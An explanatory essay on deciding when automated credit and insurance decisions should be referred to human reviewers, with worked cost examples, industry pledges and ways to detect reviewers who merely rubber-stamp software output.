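Treating refusals more strictly than approvals makes sense for health care, where a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment and a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. It suits lending less well, because a loan the borrower can't repay also harms the borrower, who is unlikely to ask for a review of an approval. The Consumer Credit Directive deals with this mainly by barring lenders from granting credit unless their assessment shows that the borrower is likely to repay. Software can make that assessment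 alone if Article 22 allows it.

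## Choosing an arrangement and checking that it works

A firm can decide which cases to refer to a person by comparing what human review gains with what it costs. On average, review gains the error gap multiplied by the loss from an error. It costs the reviewer's time, plus whatever the applicant and the firm lose while the case waits. The firm should refer a case when:

error gap × loss from an error > cost of review + cost of waiting × hours of delay

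Both sides should count the applicant's losses as well as the firm's. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan to a courier whose van needs repairs may lose $40 of profit, but the courier may lose a week's income.

To test whether the deadline matters, the firm can compare the arrangements again without counting the cost of waiting. If the same arrangement still comes out best, the deadline is not the reason for choosing it.

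### Three illustrative cases

The figures here are invented, and a firm would replace them with its own:

| | Checkout credit | Refused storm claim | Emergency loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error gap | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Loss from an error | $60 | $8,000 | $1,000 |
| Gain from review | $1.20 | $160 | $30 |
| Cost of review | $4 | $25 | $10 |
| Cost of waiting | Any amount | 24 hours × $2 = $48 | 24 hours × $3 = $72 |
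| Who should decide | Software | A person | Software |
| Who should decide if waiting is free | Software | A person | A person |

For the checkout credit, a reviewer would cost $4 and save an average of $1.20. The loan is too small to justify a review, so software should decide even if the shopper would be happy to wait until next week.

In the storm case, software has recommended refusing a claim for a damaged roof. The insurer has already paid for a hotel, so delay costs the family only $2 an hour. A human review gains $160 and costs $73 with the delay included, or $25 without it, so a person should decide whether or not the delay is counted. The review would still be worthwhile if it took 67 hours.

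The deadline changes whether a person or software should decide only for the emergency loan. Human review gains $30 and costs $10, but a day's wait adds $72, which makes software the better choice. But the review takes only minutes, and the loan spends most of the 24 hours in a queue. If the lender sets up a desk where staff answer within an hour, review and waiting together cost $13, and a person should decide.

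Keeping reviewers on duty costs extra, but even if that doubled the cost of a review to $20, the total would be only $23. A small lender might pay more. For the one with eight unclear cases a day, keeping someone available costs $87.50 per review. Unless its reviewer has other work between cases, that lender can fairly cite the borrower's urgent need as a reason to let software decide.

The error gap is the hardest of these figures to estimate, so it helps to work out how big it must be for review to be worth its cost. For the checkout credit, the gap must be above 6.7%, which is $4 divided by $60. The threshold is 0.9% for the storm claim and 1.3% for the emergency loan with a one-hour desk. A firm that can't tell whether its gap is 2% or 4% would therefore make the same decision in each case with either figure.

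### What the calculation leaves out

An average error gap can hide unfairness. Suppose 1,000 people apply for checkout credit. Human review makes no difference for the 900 with long credit records, but it lowers the error rate by 20 percentage points for the 100 who recently moved to the country. The average gap is only 2 percentage points, so software would decide every case. But reviewing a newcomer's application gains $12 on average and costs $4. A lender that relied on the average would leave newcomers with all the errors that review could have prevented.

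The calculation also gives more human attention to people with more money at stake. An $8,000 error on a storm claim counts for much more than a $60 error at a checkout, even if the shopper is poor and the homeowner is rich.

Some applicants have a right to human judgment, whatever it costs. Many EU borrowers can ask for a review, and a patient in California is entitled to a clinician's decision before an insurer refuses treatment on medical grounds. A firm should treat these rights as limits on which arrangements it can choose, because it can't weigh them against the $4 cost of a review.

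The calculation treats each case separately, but every referral makes the queue longer for other people. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a formal version of the rule. In its model, an AI system answers a question with some level of confidence, and a policy either accepts the answer or refers the case to experts. The best policy refers a case when the expected cost of a wrong answer is greater than the cost of the experts' time plus the extra waiting the referral adds, now and later. When the experts are busier, the policy accepts less reliable answers.

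Suppose one reviewer handles all the emergency loans and spends 12 minutes on each. An applicant with 32 people ahead waits 6.6 hours, so review and waiting cost $29.80, just under the $30 gain. With 33 people ahead, they cost $30.40, so software should decide. The limit would be lower if the lender also counted the delay to people who apply later.

A firm could abuse this reasoning by employing so few reviewers that the queue is always long and the calculation usually favors software. Saketos and colleagues take the experts' capacity as given, but a lender chooses its own, so it should first work out whether hiring another reviewer would pay for itself. They also assume that experts are always right, but loan officers make mistakes.

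### Letting software approve and people refuse

A company can keep both speed and human review by letting software approve cases instantly and having people make the refusals. Many American health insurers have pledged to do this for prior authorization. AHIP and BCBSA's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation by two insurance trade associations, summarizes the policy as "AI Limited to Approvals". A licensed clinician has to review every refusal made on medical grounds. The insurers aim to give at least 80% of approvals in real time by 2027.

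The 80% target applies only to requests that a doctor submits electronically with all the necessary documents, according to AJMC's *FAQ* (2026). Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and approves 880. If half of those 880 arrive complete and in electronic form, the insurer meets its target by approving 352 of those 440 instantly, or 35% of all requests.

Patients whose requests go to a clinician don't have to wait long either. The median response to a standard request took about one day in 2025, according to MedCity News (2026).

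The weakness is that the clinician may do no more than sign. The commitment sets no minimum time for a review, and AHIP and BCBSA describe it as something insurers already do. One signatory is Cigna, whose doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reports that recent lawsuits accuse insurers of refusing claims within seconds.

The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments* objects that insurers haven't clearly defined "real time" and that the target rewards speed over careful review. A hurried approval rarely hurts a patient, so the objection about speed matters mainly if the pressure to be quick also affects refusals. In a survey of doctors cited by AJMC, only 33% expected the pledge to make a meaningful difference.

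Lemonade (2021) made a similar promise on its blog, writing that it had never let AI reject claims automatically and never would. But Mind Matters (2021), an opinion site, quotes a statement that the company's claims bot could still reject claims by following preset rules. The promise therefore doesn't rule out rejections that no person has seen. That is reasonable if the policy lapsed a month before the accident, but much less so if someone has to judge whether a dog's torn ligament is a new injury.

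The scope of such a promise matters more as automation spreads. Lemonade states in its annual report for 2025, though not in its shareholder letter, that it had automated roughly 55% of claims by the end of the year. The share was about a third before the company went public in 2020.

People who are supposed to make the refusals may also give them the least attention. *Meaningful human involvement*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes how British employers use software that scores job applicants. The ICO often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' answers. In one of its case studies, a manager studies the candidates the software has marked green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The manager clicks "reject" each time, but the software has in effect made the decision. A loan officer with a long list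 of low scores could easily form the same habit.

### Provisional decisions and small limits

A provisional decision lets the applicant start while a person takes longer to make the full decision. The health insurers' pledge includes a similar arrangement. When a patient changes insurers during treatment, the new insurer honors the old one's approval for 90 days, which gives it time to decide whether to keep paying while the treatment continues. The commitment covers only the same service from a provider in the new insurer's network, and the National Health Law Program considers it far from a robust guarantee.

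A lender could handle the emergency loan similarly by paying $200 at once and reviewing the other $800 the next day. If the $200 covers the emergency, waiting for the rest might cost 50 cents an hour instead of $3. The review and a day's wait would then cost $22 in total and gain $24 (3% of $800), so a person could decide without a one-hour desk.

The borrower may make commitments before getting the final answer. If a garage takes the engine apart for a $200 deposit and the lender then refuses the remaining $800, the borrower may be worse off than if the lender had refused immediately.

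A lender can reduce the harm from a mistaken approval by keeping first loans small. Tala, which lends through a phone app in Kenya and several other countries, starts new customers with small loans and raises the limit as they repay. An insurer can instead limit which claims its software can settle. Lemonade's bot passes a claim to a person if it isn't authorized to settle the claim or has identified a concern.

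But a $50 loan is little help to someone who needs $1,000 tonight, and a fraudster can repay several small loans to qualify for a large one. Limits also don't help good customers whom the software rejects outright.

### Reviewing decisions afterwards

Some firms let software decide and have people check the results later. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the insurer fully automated 49.7% of its German pet claims in 2025 and paid simple ones within a few hours. In Australia, its managers use dashboards that compare the software's output on small claims with actual outcomes, so they can notice problems early.

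Checking a sample is cheap. The lender that receives 10,000 applications a day and spends $8 on each review could check a random 1% for $800 a day, or eight cents per application received. Those checks would also help it estimate the error gap.

Checking decisions afterwards is a good way to monitor software, but it comes too late for someone who needed the money urgently. Under draft British guidance, as summarized by the law firm Burges Salmon, a review counts as meaningful human involvement only if it takes place before the company applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. Later checks therefore work best for small payments, where a mistake mostly costs the insurer money. A company that uses them for refusals should contact the people it wrongly refused and reopen their cases. It should also look for others affected by the same problem, since a 1% sample will miss most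 of them.

### Promising a longer wait

A firm can also promise only the speed it can achieve with a reviewer. Upstart, which sells itself on speed, accepts a longer wait for home loans. Its *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports that these loans took an average of six days from application to signing in the first quarter of 2026, and that just over a quarter of them were fully automated. The example shows that a company can offer instant decisions on one product without offering them on everything. The six days don't measure how long review takes, because some of the work on a home loan has nothing to do with judging the borrower.

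The same can apply within a single product. A lender could advertise "most answers in seconds, the rest by five o'clock", which is honest as long as it has enough reviewers to keep the promise and they use the time to review cases. A faster rival may still win some of the customers who have to wait.

### Having AI prepare the file

Software can also speed up the work around a human decision. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system called Nemo, which the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle spoiled-food claims of up to A$500. Suppose a storm cuts off a customer's power for 20 hours and she loses A$250 of food. One AI agent plans the work and another protects the data. Others check her policy, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. A seventh reviews the process and writes a summary for a claims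 handler, who decides whether to pay.

The file is ready for the handler in less than five minutes. Allianz says these claims could previously take four days or more, and now take a day or just a few hours. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for a person or for the payment to go through, so the insurer could speed up claims further without removing the handler.

A well-prepared file can make review worthwhile for smaller cases. If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, the $4 review of checkout credit takes six minutes. Cutting it to one minute and 48 seconds would lower the cost to $1.20, which equals the gain from the review. But to keep that gain, the reviewer would have to catch as many mistakes in less than a third of the time.

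A person who relies on the software's summary may also repeat its mistakes. If the weather agent looks up the wrong suburb and reports that there was no storm, the handler won't be able to spot the error from the summary. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) warns that what reviewers see first affects their judgment, and that they are more likely to consider something a risk when the software shows them a risk score. An insurer could reduce both problems by linking each statement in the summary to its evidence and hiding the recommendation until the handler has formed a view.

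### Time per review and decisions changed

In any arrangement that relies on reviewers, they can start approving decisions after launch without really checking them. The simplest warning sign is how little time they spend on each case. The Dutch Data Protection Authority sets no minimum, because the time a reviewer needs depends on the decision, but a firm can find its own by timing careful staff on sample cases. If opening and reading the documents takes at least 90 seconds, a reviewer who approves a refusal in eight seconds hasn't reviewed it.

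Average review times can hide very short reviews. Someone who spends five seconds on each of 90 cases and 20 minutes on each of another ten averages just over two minutes. The median, five seconds, is much more informative. Long times can also mislead, because a reviewer may leave a file open during lunch. And if managers reward a minimum time, reviewers may simply wait before they click.

The share of decisions that reviewers change is a useful second measure. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of referred cases and a careful reviewer catches half of those mistakes. The reviewer should change about 5% of decisions, or 20 out of 400. A reviewer who changes none of the 400 is probably signing them without checking. A low share is less worrying if the software is accurate on those cases, which the firm can check by having an experienced colleague review some of them independently. A high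 share isn't necessarily good, since a timid reviewer changes many correct approvals into refusals.

Reviewers may also agree with the software because they're afraid to disagree. The Dutch authority cites Polish employment offices, where a handbook told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff rarely overruled the algorithm because they feared punishment. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for auditing AI systems, recommends logging every override and the reasons for it, which could create the same fear. A firm could ask reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well, so that agreeing isn't the easier choice.

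### Appeals

Successful appeals reveal some of the mistakes that reviewers missed. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the prior authorization refusals in private Medicare plans that year, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 93 of every 1,000 refusals, at least in part.

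Those figures don't give a reliable error rate for refusals. An insurer could use them to say that only 9% of its refusals were wrong, but that looks too low because many people with good cases never appeal. A critic could assume that the 885 refusals that weren't appealed were wrong just as often as the ones that were, and say 81%. That is likely too high, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But some reversals happen because a doctor sends a missing document, and in those cases the reviewer may have made the right decision with the information available.

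Changes over time are also hard to interpret. For 2025, KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives a reversal rate of 67% for private Medicare plans, 47% for privately run Medicaid plans and 43% for plans on the federal insurance marketplace. The drop from 80.7% to 67% may not mean that Medicare insurers got better at deciding what to refuse, because the 2025 analysis covered only 14 insurers.

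An insurer can learn more by re-examining a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. If experienced clinicians review 100 of them and find ten mistakes, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which is still a wide range but far narrower than 9% to 81%.

### Planted test cases

A firm can test whether reviewers are paying attention by giving them cases with deliberate mistakes. The Dutch authority compares this to mystery shopping, in which a company checks its own service by sending pretend customers. A lender might attach someone else's payslip to a file, or recommend refusing an applicant who clearly meets the rules. The test should include both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, or a reviewer could pass by being suspicious of everybody.

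Planted cases can reveal problems that don't show up in the other measures. Two reviewers might both take six minutes and change 5% of decisions, yet one finds eight of ten planted mistakes and the other finds two. A small difference means less, because a reviewer who normally catches 80% of mistakes will fairly often catch only six or seven out of ten, though they will catch five or fewer only about 3% of the time.

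Testing reviewers with fake files can give misleadingly good results if the planted mistakes are too obvious. Catching a salary with an extra zero shows that a reviewer is paying attention, but not that they can judge a struggling business. Reviewers may also learn to recognize the fake files.

The Dutch authority also suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm. If a reviewer agrees with the software 99% of the time when they can see its recommendations and 80% when they can't, they are probably following them. The authority published its advice for consultation in March 2025 and had its guidelines ready by the end of July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

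### Referrals that drift towards zero

The share of cases that software refers to people may fall after launch because the software has become more accurate, or because nobody checks the cases in which it is confident. In the model that Saketos and colleagues use, the system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends that answer to an expert. If the first few answers of some kind happen to be correct, the system may wrongly rate all such answers as reliable and stop referring them. It then gets no evidence that could correct the rating.

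Saketos and colleagues propose assuming that the software is less accurate than it looks until experts have checked enough of its answers. Suppose a lender expects 10,000 applications. Reviewers have checked 100 cases in which the software had the same level of confidence, and it was right in 95. Under the Saketos formula, the lender should treat the software as about 78% accurate on such cases. If it were right in 950 out of 1,000, the figure would rise to about 91%. The lender therefore refers more cases to reviewers at first and fewer as more answers are checked.

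Lenders get more feedback than this model assumes, but only about the people they approve. A fall in referrals to human reviewers is therefore most dangerous among refused applicants, because the lender doesn't find out whether they would have repaid. If referrals drop from 8% of applications to 2%, the lender should have people review a random sample of the cases that the software now decides alone, and approve a few refused applicants to see whether they repay. It should also check whether a manager has changed the software's confidence threshold to spend less on reviewers.

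A steady referral rate can be misleading. If the economy changes and the software doesn't detect the change, it may keep referring 8% of cases to human reviewers when it should refer 20%.

The ICO's audit guide recommends a fallback, such as returning to manual review when the software's error rate exceeds a limit the firm has set. This works only if the firm still has people who can review cases, and the fully automated car lenders had none when the pandemic began. Before launch, a lender should decide which results would make it stop automatic refusals, and keep enough trained reviewers to decide those cases instead.
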